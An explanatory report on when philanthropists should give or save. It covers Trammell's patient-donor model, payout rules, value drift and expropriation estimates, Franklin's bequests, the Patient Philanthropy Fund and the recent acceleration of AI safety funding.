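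The promise has to be binding, because if the impatient donor ignored it and saved only a third of a unit, the patient donor would be tempted to give the full unit anyway. Trammell suggested such pledges in a podcast interview with Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020), *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’...*. For example, a donor might promise to match spending on cash transfers or risk research in 20 years, which would make waiting more attractive to less patient donors.

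Borrowing limits also help the patient donor. A charity that depends on yearly donations can't easily spend its future income now. If the impatient donor can never spend more than 2% of their total resources, including future income, in a year, they never run out, and they lose the advantage of spending first. With equal funds, the patient donor starts giving immediately and can bring total spending to their ideal level every year.

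### How much does a patient donor gain by waiting?

Trammell measures the gain as the share of their fund that a patient donor would give up to be free to wait, rather than have to spend at a less patient rate. He proves that this share approaches 100% for a small enough donor. The limit on the impatient donor's spending, by contrast, never costs that donor nearly everything.

A little extra money adds hardly anything while the impatient donor is spending heavily, but it can make a large difference after that donor's money has run out. A smaller patient fund has to wait longer, because the impatient donor has more to spend first, though each of its dollars eventually does more good.

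The table applies Trammell's formulas to the example. The last column compares waiting to a policy in which both donors spend 2% of their funds every year.

| Patient donor's share of all the money | Years before they give, if both fix plans in advance | Years before they give, if both can revise plans | Share of their fund they would give up to be free to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 26% |
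| 90% | 10 | 6 | 28% |
| 50% | 55 | 40 | 39% |
| 10% | 147 | 124 | 72% |
| 1% | 265 | 240 | 96% |

These results depend heavily on the patient donor's discount rate. If it were 0.5% instead of 1%, even a sole funder would give up 80% of the fund, and a donor with half the money would give up 98%.

They also assume that no new donors arrive after the impatient donor's money runs out, but a cause that is still important in 124 years would probably attract some. In the 2020 interview, Trammell considered a two-thirds chance that new money would make a long-term fund almost worthless. That would cut the fund's expected value to about a third, which he thought unlikely to change the conclusion by itself. For the donor in the table with a tenth of the money, it would eliminate the gain from waiting, though with a discount rate of 0.5% that donor would still do much better by waiting. All these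 figures also assume that the fund survives the wait.

### What payout rules cost

American law requires charitable foundations to pay out at least 5% of their assets each year. Trammell notes that a foundation that earns 7% and pays out the minimum grows by about 2% a year, the same rate as the economy. One purpose of such rules is to stop foundations from accumulating too much influence. He cites a 1961 newspaper report of fears that trusts designed to grow for centuries would eventually own "all the total value of the world".

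How much the 5% rule hurts a patient funder depends mostly on γ. With a return of 7%, a discount rate of 1% and γ = 1, a sole funder would want to spend only 1% a year, and the rule would be as bad as losing 91% of the fund. With γ = 2, the same funder would want to spend 4%, and the loss would be only 6%. Trammell's result for small donors still holds when γ is 2, but the losses approach 100% much more slowly. If the other donor has a discount rate of 3%, and so wants to spend exactly 5% a year, the rule is as bad as losing about 19% of the fund for a patient donor with a tenth of the money, and about 42% for one with a hundredth.

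These are losses by the patient donor's standards. Legislators with a higher discount rate could reasonably see the rule as an improvement, because it moves money to earlier recipients, whom they care more about. In June 2021, Senators Angus King and Charles Grassley introduced a bill that would have extended payout requirements to donor-advised funds, accounts in which donors set money aside for charity and decide later where to give it. These funds held almost $150 billion, and contributions had been growing faster than payments to charities. Critics called this unjustified withholding, or even tax evasion.

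Trammell argues that the same pattern could come from patient donors waiting for less patient ones to spend. He put an inheritance into such a fund while still at school and has kept adding to it. But a donor who has lost interest in charity would also leave the money invested, so low payouts are weak evidence of motives. Both kinds of donor get the tax advantages of these accounts, which gives the public a reason to ask for more than a donor's word.

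### When governments are the other funder

Governments are often the largest funders of a cause, and voters' concerns can make them impatient. A patient foundation would then do best to leave a problem to governments while they are willing to pay, and to spend when their support falls short. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Trammell told Wiblin and colleagues that patient donors should probably keep waiting. He expected most of the harm to come within a few years, and governments and impatient donors readily fund such problems. He preferred to save for crises with unusually long-lasting effects. Inside Philanthropy (2021) reported that when he helped set up a patient philanthropy fund in 2021, he expected it to do the most good when need rose sharply or other funding fell.

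Governments can also be more patient than the people they govern. If such a government saves on behalf of future citizens, households may respond by saving less. Economists who study this problem often recommend that the government instead subsidise private investment and tax consumption. A foundation has no such power over other donors, although a matching pledge works in a similar way.

The model also applies to agreements between countries. Trammell points out that governments publish different discount rates, and that agreements which ignore these differences may break down. His example is the American withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement in 2017, which coincided with official guidance that gave less weight to the future. This is weak evidence, because a change of president led to both. But a threat of higher emissions decades from now would deter an impatient government less than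 a patient one.

### Do donors react this way?

Some evidence suggests that donors differ in patience. In a survey of people involved in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, 377 answered a question about pure time preference that was included at Trammell's request. Forty-four per cent reported a rate of zero, and 10% reported 5% a year or more. It is much less clear that donors adjust their giving to each other's savings. In 2020, Trammell thought that Open Philanthropy, a much larger funder with similar aims, would probably offset most of what the podcast's listeners funded, spending on average about an extra dollar for every dollar they saved.

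Many donors may not react at all. Some care only about what they give, which economists call warm-glow giving. Others may doubt that a fund which has paid out nothing for decades ever will. In the model, an impatient donor of either kind spends 2% of their own fund every year and never exhausts it. A patient donor with a tenth of the money should still wait, but for 110 years instead of 124, and would give up 90% of their fund to be allowed to wait, compared with 72% before. The patient donor is better off when others ignore or distrust them, because nobody rushes to spend first. Outside the model, distrust is more dangerous because it can lead to stricter payout laws.

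Trammell also considers whether the split holds when benefits continue long after the money is spent, as with schools, research or protection against extinction. Patient donors can still have reason to wait, because a foundation that doesn't build a school today can invest the money and build more schools later. If an impatient donor is indifferent between one school now and two in 20 years, a more patient donor will prefer the two later. The same holds for extinction risk if a dollar invested now would buy a larger reduction in risk later. But both donors should spend now if now is the best chance to reduce the risk.

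Trammell proves that the split still occurs under fairly general conditions when benefits are delayed, but only for donors who fix their plans in advance. He does not work out what happens if donors can keep revising their plans.

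## How do returns, value drift and expropriation affect a fund that waits?

A donor who waits 124 years for others to spend their money needs a fund that lasts that long and still serves its original purpose. If the fund earns a return of r and has a yearly chance x of losing everything, then

average size after t years = starting size × e^((r − x)t).

Such a loss can come from value drift, when the people in control stop pursuing the donor's aims, or from expropriation, which here covers outright seizure, theft, war, taxation and changes in the law. The table shows a $1 million fund earning 5% a year after inflation.

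| Yearly chance of losing everything | Chance of lasting a century | Average size after a century |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $148 million |
| 0.5% | 61% | $90 million |
| 1% | 37% | $55 million |
| 2% | 14% | $20 million |
| 5% | 0.7% | $1 million |

With a 5% chance of loss, only one fund in 148 survives. That fund holds $148 million, so the average across all the funds is no better than the original $1 million. A donor whose cause has diminishing returns should then give now, because the last dollar of $148 million does less good than the last dollar of $1 million.

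### What return can a fund expect?

American shares have returned about 7% a year after inflation since 1926. But investors in 1926 couldn't have known that the American market would do so well, and looking only at successful markets gives too high a figure. In *The case for investing to give later*, Hoeijmakers (2020), then a researcher at the charity Founders Pledge, points out that other markets did much worse and some, such as the Rio de Janeiro Stock Exchange, no longer exist. He uses a real return of about 5% a year, which Credit Suisse's yearbook (Dimson, Marsh and Staunton) gives for global shares between 1900 and 2019. With continuous compounding, a fund of $1 million would grow to $148 million in a century at 5%, compared with $1.1 billion at 7%.

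Hoeijmakers thinks a 5% return may be too low an estimate, partly because official price indices probably overstate inflation. He also thinks a skilled investor could earn 7% by taking more risk, for example by investing in start-ups. But many countries restrict how much risk charities can take with their investments.

Recent returns have been far higher. According to Cambridge Associates' *Foundation Annual Investment Pool Returns CY2025* (2026), shares in emerging markets and in developed markets outside North America both returned more than 30% in dollar terms in 2025. Part of that came from a weaker dollar, and one such year would raise a 125-year average by only about 0.2 percentage points.

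Luck affects a fund's final value even over a century. If yearly returns are independent and have a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, a fund that would typically reach $148 million has about a one-in-six chance of ending below $27 million and a similar chance of ending above $800 million.

Costs compound too. A fee of 1% a year takes 63% of the final sum over a century, while a fee of 0.1% takes about 10%. A one-fifth tax on a 5% return costs as much as the 1% fee, so a patient donor has good reason to use a tax-exempt charity. But if that charity is an American foundation, the rule that it pay out 5% of its assets each year would cancel out a real return of 5%.

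Such a foundation can still hold money for a future opportunity. Klausner (2003), in *When Time Isn't Money*, reports that the Gates Foundation was paying out about the legal minimum while it waited for an AIDS vaccine. Bill Gates said the foundation would pay to distribute the vaccine worldwide even if that used up its $24 billion endowment.

### Do individual donors stay committed?

*Estimating the philanthropic discount rate*, by the independent researcher Michael Dickens, collects several surveys which suggest that many people involved in effective altruism lose interest within a few years. An analysis of the movement's surveys from 2014 to 2018 suggests that about 60% of people were still involved four or five years later, so 10 to 12% left each year. Among one person's contacts, 45% were still involved after five years, a loss of about 15% a year. In the 2018 survey, 40% of those who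 had signed Giving What We Can's pledge did not report keeping it, though some may have given without reporting it.

Dickens summarises this evidence as a drift rate of roughly 10% a year. At a constant rate, only about one person in eight would remain after 20 years, but the rate would probably fall because the least committed people tend to leave first. The rate is also based on people rather than dollars, and Dickens cites a survey in which wealthier donors were less likely to drift. However, one person's contacts are a poor sample of all donors, and people who leave a movement may stop answering its surveys.

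The risk from value drift depends heavily on whether a donor has already set the money aside. Someone who planned to give from future earnings can keep them instead. A donor who has put money into a donor-advised fund can't take it back, but they can still send it to a charity their younger self would not have chosen. Hoeijmakers assumes drift of only 2% a year for a strongly committed donor who uses a legal structure of this kind and appoints trustees, but he says he is very unsure of the figure. At 2% a year, a donor has about a 67% chance of keeping to their aims over 20 years, compared with 14% at 10% a year.

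### How long do institutions last?

There is little evidence on how long institutions keep to their aims. Trammell took what he called a "cursory look" at foundations and other institutions set up over roughly the past thousand years. He tentatively put the combined rate of value drift and expropriation at 0.5% a year for those that explicitly aimed to last and had fairly well-defined values. Dickens found an estimate that nations cease to exist at the same rate.

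Ordinary charities do much worse. About 4% of American nonprofits close each year, and at that rate half would close within 17 years. Hoeijmakers treats the 4% rate as an upper limit for a patient fund, since most charities have to keep raising money and many close for reasons other than losing their assets.

A fair sample of institutions is hard to choose. *Long Term Investment Fund at Founders Pledge*, a plan from January 2020, lists possible case studies that include the Wellcome Trust, the Nobel Foundation, university trusts and the Catholic Church. Most of these are famous survivors, so they are poor evidence of how often such institutions fail. The plan also lists waqfs, which are Islamic charitable endowments. Founders usually intended waqfs to be permanent, but many failed.

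Trammell argued that counting failed waqfs can exaggerate the danger, because many of them closed at the same time. Suppose that each year there is a 0.5% chance that conquest destroys every waqf in a region. A waqf there then has a 0.7% chance of lasting a thousand years. If a founder divided $1 billion among a billion waqfs and one conquest destroyed them all, someone who treated the failures as independent would conclude that a waqf's chance of survival was below one in a billion.

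*Perhaps the many failed philanthropies were not meant to be permanent?*, an essay that quotes this argument, replies that no institutional structure can keep a charity accumulating wealth for centuries. Trammell is right about the statistics, but the same reasoning weakens the evidence from survivors. If a thousand old foundations have lasted because they are in the same few peaceful countries, they provide much less evidence than a thousand independent successes would.

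Stock market history is a better record of large-scale seizure. In Dimson, Marsh and Staunton's data on 23 major countries from 1900 to 2018, governments seized assets nationwide in only two, Russia and China, both after communist revolutions. That is about 0.07% a year, or 0.05% when weighted by market size. Dickens expects the risk to be lower in rich countries, where the data contain no such case. Doubling the 0.05% to allow for seizures aimed at particular people gives 0.1%, which he suspects is too high.

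A large charitable fund may be a more tempting target for expropriation than ordinary shareholders, especially if it has given away little for decades. Dickens notes that forecasters on Metaculus gave donor-advised funds a somewhat higher risk of expropriation, although few people had made predictions. If the average return already includes what investors lost in Russia and China, a donor should not subtract those losses again to account for expropriation.

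Donors can reduce the chance of losing everything by dividing their money between countries. A fund with a 0.5% yearly chance of total loss has a 39% chance of failing within a century. Two such funds with independent risks have only about a 15% chance of both failing. The average amount left is the same, but the money does more good on average if the cause has diminishing returns. Dickens similarly recommends that large donors guard against value drift by giving some of their money to others who share their aims. He thinks few do so partly because they don't trust other people to keep those aims.

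### What happened to Franklin's money?

Benjamin Franklin's bequests to Boston and Philadelphia lasted for two centuries but grew much more slowly than he had hoped. According to Founders Pledge's *Investing to give report* (2020), the French mathematician Charles-Joseph Mathon de la Cour joked in a 1784 parody that Franklin would favour investing money for hundreds of years to pay for utopian projects. Franklin was amused, thanked him for the suggestion and left £1,000 to each city.

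Benjamin Franklin died in 1790 and left each city £1,000. For the first hundred years, the cities were to lend the money at low interest to young tradesmen, as The Franklin Institute's *Benjamin Franklin’s Donor Story* explains. Franklin expected each £1,000 to grow to £131,000, which implies growth of 5% a year. Each city would then spend £100,000 on public works and reinvest the other £31,000. At the same rate, that would grow to £4,061,000 after another century, with £1,061,000 going to the city and £3 million to the state.

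By 1907, Philadelphia's fund held $172,350. Philanthropy Roundtable's *What “Miracle of Compound Interest”?* puts this at less than a fourth of Franklin's projection and attributes the shortfall partly to the decline of the apprenticeship system. Franklin's £1,000 bequest was worth about $4,400 when he died, so the fund had grown by about 3.1% a year before adjusting for inflation. The Franklin Institute, a science museum, received $133,076, and the rest stayed invested.

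Boston's fund was worth about $4.5 million by 1990 according to *Benjamin Franklin's 'Penny Saved' Means Training Dollars for 2 Cities* (Woltman, 1990), or $5 million according to Founders Pledge. Accounts of Philadelphia's fund differ more, with values of about $520,000 (Woltman), $2 million (Mental Floss, *200 Year Old Gift from Benjamin Franklin to Boston and Philadelphia*) and $2.3 million (Founders Pledge). Franklin's target for each city was about $18 million at the exchange rate of his time. Boston reached about a quarter of that, and Philadelphia about a ninth if the $2 million figure is right. A small shortfall in returns can produce a gap this large, because a fund that earns 4% a year instead of 5% ends up about 85% smaller after 200 years.

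The purpose of the money also changed. The cities loosened the original restrictions, and more than 7,000 medical students in Boston received loans between 1960 and 1990. Snopes' *Did Ben Franklin Leave $2,000 Each to Boston and Philadelphia?* describes how Pennsylvania later divided much of the Philadelphia money among community foundations. Some of this might count as value drift, but Franklin wanted to help young people learn a trade, and loans to students seem close to that aim. Strict rules against value drift can prevent sensible changes like these, and a fund that could lend only to apprentices would eventually have had few people to help.

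About 76% of Franklin's fund in Massachusetts was due to go to the state. This was not expropriation, because his own figures gave the state 74%.

The survival of both of Franklin's funds is weak evidence about the risk of total loss. Two independent funds would have a 13% chance of both lasting 200 years if the yearly risk were 0.5%, and a 67% chance if it were 0.1%. But Franklin's bequests are famous largely because they lasted, and similar funds that failed early would have attracted much less attention.

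### Why do the overall estimates differ?

Founders Pledge's 2020 report examines whether a donor with $1 million should give it now or invest it for ten years. It multiplies the growth in the money by the chance that the fund still serves its purpose and by the change in how much good each dollar can do. The report estimates that investing does nine times as much good as giving now, on average, and has a 70% chance of doing more good. The 90% range for the ratio of good done by investing to good done by giving now is 0.1 to almost 40.

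Nearly all of the ninefold gain comes from expected improvements in giving opportunities. A 5% return increases the money by 65% in ten years, so even with no losses, each dollar would have to do more than five times as much good as it does today. The experts surveyed for the report expected large gains because research on how to help the long-term future is so new, but they did not all agree. Helping people alive today is a better-studied problem, and for donors with that goal the average ratio is only 2.1.

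Founders Pledge found that the risk of drift and loss had the least influence on its results, which makes sense over ten years. A yearly loss rate of 0.5% reduces a fund's expected value by 5% in that time, and a rate of 4% reduces it by 33%. Over a century, the same rates reduce it by 39% and 98%.

| Source | What the estimate covers | Estimate | Average size of $1 million after a century at 5%, less these losses |
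|---|---|---|---|
| Trammell | Value drift and expropriation for institutions designed to last | 0.5% a year | $90 million |
| Dickens, institutions | The same, plus extinction and the chance that AI makes money useless | 0.5 to 2.3% a year | $15 million to $90 million |
| Dickens, individuals | Value drift only | 10% a year | $7,000 |
| Hoeijmakers | Loss of assets of 0.1 to 4%, plus value drift of 2% | 2.1 to 6% a year | $0.4 million to $18 million |
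| Founders Pledge | Returns, losses and better opportunities over ten years | 9 times the impact of giving now | – |

Dickens relies on Trammell's 0.5%, so the agreement between his lower figure and Trammell's is not independent evidence. Dickens's upper figure is higher mainly because of AI. It seems to use a 1.78% yearly chance that AI makes money useless, but his table allows up to 3%. The upper limits in that table add up to about 3.8%.

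Hoeijmakers's range is higher because he starts from ordinary nonprofits and a single donor instead of institutions built to last. He made the estimates for the next few years, so the last column extends them much further than he intended. He also thinks the true loss rate is much closer to 0.1% than to 4%.

The estimates also treat learning differently. Dickens's totals leave out changes in giving opportunities, which he thinks could add or subtract as much as 10 percentage points a year. He notes that GiveWell's estimate for its most cost-effective charity fell from $2,066 per "life-saved equivalent" in 2012 to $443 in 2019, after inflation. That fall of about 20% a year is far larger than any plausible loss rate for a well-run institution. But Hoeijmakers points out that GiveWell's estimate of the cheapest way to save a life was $2,300 in both years, so the gains may come from finding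 or reassessing charities and might not continue.

Uncertainty about the loss rate favours waiting, by the same reasoning that Weitzman applied to interest rates. If the annual loss rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 4% forever, a fund has a 46% chance of lasting a century. A known rate of 0.8% would give the same chance, even though the two possible rates average 2.05%.

Hoeijmakers extends this argument to returns and learning. His best guess was that waiting multiplies a donor's impact by about 1.01 after one year but by far more than 10 after ten years. Similarly, if the good a fund can do is equally likely to shrink by 40% every year or grow by 42% every year, the average multiplier is 1.01 after one year and about 17 after ten. His result therefore requires a substantial chance of extremely fast improvement for a decade. He warned that he had spent hardly any time on most of the estimates.

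Dickens later proposed a different method in *Reverse Engineering the Philanthropic Discount Rate*. A donor could start with the discount rates that ordinary people use, which economists can study directly, and adjust for how philanthropists differ. But much of the adjustment is for pure time preference, and economists disagree about that by more than the 0.5% loss rate the method would need to detect.

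### How does the Patient Philanthropy Fund work?

Founders Pledge launched the Patient Philanthropy Fund in October 2021 with $1 million from early supporters. The fund aims to protect humanity's long-term future and may wait years, decades or even centuries for an exceptional opportunity. Inside Philanthropy called the launch "jarring" at a time when many people wanted the rich to give more in response to COVID-19, climate change and threats to democracy.

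Until such an opportunity appears, the fund invests in a low-fee global share index. It also gives away less than 1% of its assets each year, to build experience and a track record. A committee of five makes the decisions: the economists Eva Vivalt and Philip Trammell, the investor Luke Ding, Max Daniel of Open Philanthropy, and Hoeijmakers.

Founders Pledge's page for its *Patient Philanthropy Fund* lists a balance of $3,249,320. The fund granted $2,000 in 2023, $2,600 in 2024 and $5,393 in September 2025. The last and largest grant, to METR for its work on measuring AI capabilities, was less than 0.2% of the current balance.

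Giving What We Can no longer recommends the fund. It now recommends only programmes chosen by evaluators it has investigated and decided to rely on, so the change does not reflect a negative finding about the fund. Giving What We Can's *Founders Pledge* says that donors can still contribute through its website.

The fund's committee makes it harder for one person's change of mind to redirect the money, and Founders Pledge pays the running costs, so they don't reduce the fund's growth. The 2020 report recommended making such a fund legally separate from Founders Pledge to protect its assets, but the fund is still a special trust within the charity's British entity. Its global investments offer some protection if one country's stock market collapses, but not if a British court or government takes control of the trust.

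Founders Pledge plans to make the fund independent once it reaches $100 million or has existed for ten years. It explained in the discussion of *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund* that the ten-year rule applies only if the fund then holds at least $10 million. At a 5% return and without new donations, the current balance would take about 22 years to reach $10 million, so the fund will need several million dollars in donations to qualify by October 2031.

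Independence could also be expensive for a small fund. Staff costing $200,000 a year would take 2% of a $10 million fund annually, as much as Hoeijmakers allowed for value drift, but only 0.2% of a $100 million fund.

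## Should donors give sooner if decisive events may be near?

This report has so far mostly assumed that the cost of doing good rises or falls at a steady rate. If a few years could settle how the rest of history goes, donors also need to know when those years will come. Trammell's basic model allows for such years with a scale factor that is higher when opportunities are better.

Suppose a patient donor is the only funder of a cause and benefits are logarithmic. The best plan divides the fund among periods in proportion to their scale factors. If this decade has a factor of 4 and each of the next nine has a factor of 1, the donor should spend 4/13 of the fund, or 31%, this decade. With ten equal decades, the share would be 10%. The investment return doesn't affect these shares, because a higher return gives the donor more to spend later but makes each later dollar do less good.

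### Is this the most influential time in history?

Derek Parfit believed that we live at the "hinge of history". MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, interprets this as a claim about the scale factor, which he calls influentialness. A time's influentialness is the good a unit of resources can be expected to do if someone spends it directly then instead of investing it. Our time might be unusually influential because extinction risk is high now and will later fall. Another possible reason is that we are close to a "value lock-in", in which a superintelligent AI, or whoever controls it, fixes the values that govern the rest of history.

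MacAskill thinks it quite unlikely that we are among the million most influential people who will ever live. He argues that, before looking at the evidence, we should treat ourselves as a random draw from everyone who will ever live. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, our chance of being in the top million is 1 in 100 million. Raising that to 1 in 10 would take evidence about 10 million times as likely if we are in the top million as if we are not. A clinical trial that just meets the usual standard of statistical significance provides a factor of about 3, and the arguments about AI and extinction are informal.

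People also tend to overestimate the importance of their own time. More than 2,000 years ago, the Chinese statesman Li Si told his ruler that "this is the one moment in 10,000 ages". In his 2019 post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill supposes that at least one century in a hundred would produce convincing but false evidence that it was the most influential. If so, finding such evidence for our own century can raise the odds at most a hundredfold. He put the chance that this is the most influential century at 0.1 to 1%, but called those figures very unstable.

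His other argument is that knowledge keeps improving. A well-educated European in 1600 believed in witches and werewolves and didn't know about most of the dangers that could end humanity. That person would have done better to pass money on to us than to spend it trying to improve the distant future. If people in later centuries will know much more than we do, we should likewise pass money on to them.

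### Which prior is right?

Toby Ord replied in the discussion of the 2019 post that nearly all of MacAskill's conclusion comes from his prior, the probability he assigns before looking at the evidence. Ord thinks the prior should be higher for early periods, because an extinction or a value lock-in prevents any later one. He uses Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule that if an event has not happened in n periods, the chance that it happens in the next is 1/(n + 2).

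*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the rule gives this century a chance of about 1 in 2,000. But Ord would measure history in people instead of years. About a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive today, which makes the chance around 5%, or 2.5% with a slightly different version of the rule. Ordinary evidence could easily raise either figure above 10%.

MacAskill objected that the answer Laplace's rule gives depends on when we start counting, for example from the first humans or from the industrial revolution. He also pointed out that if there will only ever be three people, the rule gives a total chance of 3/4 that one of them is the most influential, even though one of them must be. Ord answered that he would use the rule only for events that prevent later ones, and such an event may never happen. He thought MacAskill's method proved too much, since it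 implied almost no chance of extinction or lock-in over the next century.

*The hinge of history hypothesis* (Mogensen 2022) traces this problem to MacAskill's definition, which assumes that humanity will survive and have an enormous number of descendants. If we knew that, we would have no reason to hurry to prevent extinction. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the 7.7 billion people alive today are the last, and a 90% chance that a hundred trillion more will follow. Dividing a million by the expected number of people gives a chance of about 1 in 90 million of being in the top million. The correct method averages the chances in the two cases, which gives about 1 in 77,000. This is still low, but more than a thousand times higher.

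Donors need a narrower comparison than either of these, because they can ignore people whom no fund could reach. MacAskill accepts that the next thousand years or so may be what matters, though he still thinks it unlikely that we can do more good than anyone else in that period. But if each of the next hundred decades starts with an equal chance of being the most influential, this decade's chance is 1 in 100, and evidence that raises the odds a hundredfold would bring it to about one half. That is strong evidence, but a donor could reasonably look for it in the progress of AI. Looking there would be hopeless if the evidence had to raise the odds by a factor of 10 million.

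MacAskill considers rapid growth the strongest evidence that our time is special. If the economy grew by 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would produce 10^19 times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy, so the present pace must be temporary. Fast technological change also makes it more likely that someone will soon discover a decisive technology. He thinks this is evidence that the next few centuries in general are special, not the present decade in particular.

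### When does a temporary danger favour spending now?

Suppose that a dollar spent today reduces a temporary risk k times as much as a dollar spent in T years. Waiting is better only if

q × e^(rT) > k,

where r is the investment return and q is the chance that the world and the fund both survive and the danger is still ahead. If k is 3 and the return is 5%, a donor who is sure of all this must wait 22 years to do as much good as they could today. If there is a 2% chance each year that the opportunity will be lost, the wait is 37 years.

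The table shows how many times as much good a dollar given today can do as one given later before waiting stops being worthwhile, again assuming a 5% return. If the figure is below 1, a donor should wait only if later dollars do more good than today's.

| Years of waiting | 0.5% yearly chance of losing the opportunity | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 1.57 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
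| 20 | 2.46 | 1.00 | 0.37 |

Trammell's estimate of 0.5% a year covers only value drift and expropriation. AI adds the chance that the danger will be over, for better or worse, before the donor spends anything. A rate of 5% a year amounts to a 39% chance over ten years. For donors who put the chance above 39%, waiting ten years at ordinary returns makes sense only if they expect later dollars to do more good. If the danger rises and falls over centuries, as on Trammell and Aschenbrenner's Kuznets curve, a patient fund can still be useful long after the peak.

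Changes in the effectiveness of AI safety work support both giving sooner and waiting. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes how better AI models had made experimental safety research easier by early 2025. By then the funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, could support promising research that had not existed a few years before, which is a reason to have saved.

But some of Coefficient Giving's early grants also grew in value. In 2019, it gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The first group had five fellows. MATS now trains several groups a year, each of about 100 people, and reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Coefficient Giving chose this example because it went well, so the average early grant probably did much less.

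### Could AI make a patient fund richer?

The calculation so far assumes a return of 5%, but AI could raise returns well above that. At 30% a year, a fund would grow 4.5-fold in five years, compared with 1.3-fold at 5%. A donor could then justify waiting even if a dollar given today were up to four times as effective as one given in five years, provided the high returns arrived before the danger did, since a catastrophe early in the boom would leave no time to spend the gains.

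Donors can also choose investments that pay most in the futures where donors most need money, which is called mission hedging. Suppose AI is equally likely to advance quickly or slowly. A global share fund grows by half in either case. A fund of AI companies grows to 2.5 times its original value if progress is fast and loses half its value if progress is slow, so both funds have the same average return. If a dollar spent on safety does four units of good when progress is fast and one when it is slow, a dollar invested in the global fund does 3.75 units of good on average, and a dollar invested in the AI fund does 5.25.

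This works only if AI shares do well when the danger is greatest and the donor can sell them in time. AI shares do not necessarily rise with the danger, since Nvidia's share price did not rise consistently around the releases that Andrews and Farboodi studied.

Mission hedging can also backfire if many other donors hold the same shares. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports an estimate that the planned stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Giving away a tenth of that each year would provide almost $40 billion annually, though much of it would go to other causes. In the example above, suppose rapid AI progress made these donors so rich that an extra dollar for safety did only half a unit of good. Each dollar invested in the AI fund would then do 0.88 units of good on average,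 compared with 1.13 for the global fund. A new donor might therefore do better with assets that hold their value if AI companies disappoint.

### What are large funders doing?

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, has decided to spend faster. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the organisation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone, as much as in all of 2025.

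Its plans seem to have changed quickly. In a March 2026 letter, chief executive Alexander Berger wrote that people who expected advanced AI soon had made much more accurate forecasts than he had. Good Ventures, the foundation that provides most of the money, was eager to give faster. But he said AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because he would put longer-term growth first if he had to choose.

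The two main reasons Coefficient Giving now gives for urgency are that transformative AI may arrive within a few years and that a wave of new donations may be coming. It argues that money today is worth more to organisations than money in two years, because they need time to hire and plan. At a 5% return, a fund grows by about 11% in two years, so giving now is better if a dollar today does over 11% more good than a dollar given then. That seems plausible for a growing organisation, but nobody has measured the difference.

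Other funders also plan to give much more. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the following figures for AI safety alone. Many are the compiler's best guesses, and some grants may appear under more than one funder.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
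| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |

Across all the funders in the bulletin, giving rises from about $550 million to $1.8 billion. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to total spending, that value falls by more than two-thirds in a single year, and a donor who waited through 2025 would have needed to triple their money to achieve as much. New organisations and research projects reduce this loss by creating more uses for the money.

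Some donations are delayed only because there are too few grantmakers. In May 2026, Coefficient Giving was recruiting them through the post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. It expected each new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in their first year, and said that without them the money would usually stay in an account for another year. A commenter named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million. The reply was that good organisations may still lack money because further grants fall below Coefficient Giving's standard or because its staff have no time to review them. A smaller donor with time to investigate such organisations may therefore have good opportunities now, even though billions remain unspent elsewhere.

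### Saving and spending at the same time

Advocates of patience think donors should spend in some circumstances. Trammell wants patient donors to save for crises with long-lasting effects, and a catastrophe caused by AI would be one. The Patient Philanthropy Fund has nevertheless kept almost all its money invested.

A commenter on the forum post *The funding conversation we left unfinished* thinks Trammell's advice has held up very well because, if donors had followed it, they might have put aside much of the money that came from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. That is a good argument for keeping reserves when funding depends on one company, but it has little bearing on whether AI safety needs the money now or in thirty years.

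MacAskill suggested combining saving with movement building and research, especially in social science and moral philosophy. He also thought even a 0.1% chance that we live at the most influential time might justify spending significant resources on the dangers that would make it so influential. He defines investment to include recruiting altruists, and Mogensen objects that this leaves the boundary between investing and spending unclear. For example, training AI safety researchers produces some research now and means more people can use a larger budget later. Coefficient Giving thinks most of its AI work would be worth doing even if transformative AI were a long way off.

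The rule for dividing a fund between periods also suggests how much to spend now. Let p be the chance that the decisive events come within a few years, after which saved money would be useless. If they come later, assume that only the saved money helps. With logarithmic benefits,

share to spend now = mp/(mp + 1 − p),

where m is how many times as much good a given budget does if the events come soon. With p at 30%, donors should spend 30% of their money in the next few years if m is 1 and 56% if m is 3. With p at only 10% and m at 3, they should still spend 25%. Work that helps in both cases, such as training researchers, would justify spending more.

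These shares apply to all the money available for a cause, so an individual donor should consider what other donors are doing. A small donor should give everything now if the others will spend too little over the next few years, and save everything if they will spend too much.
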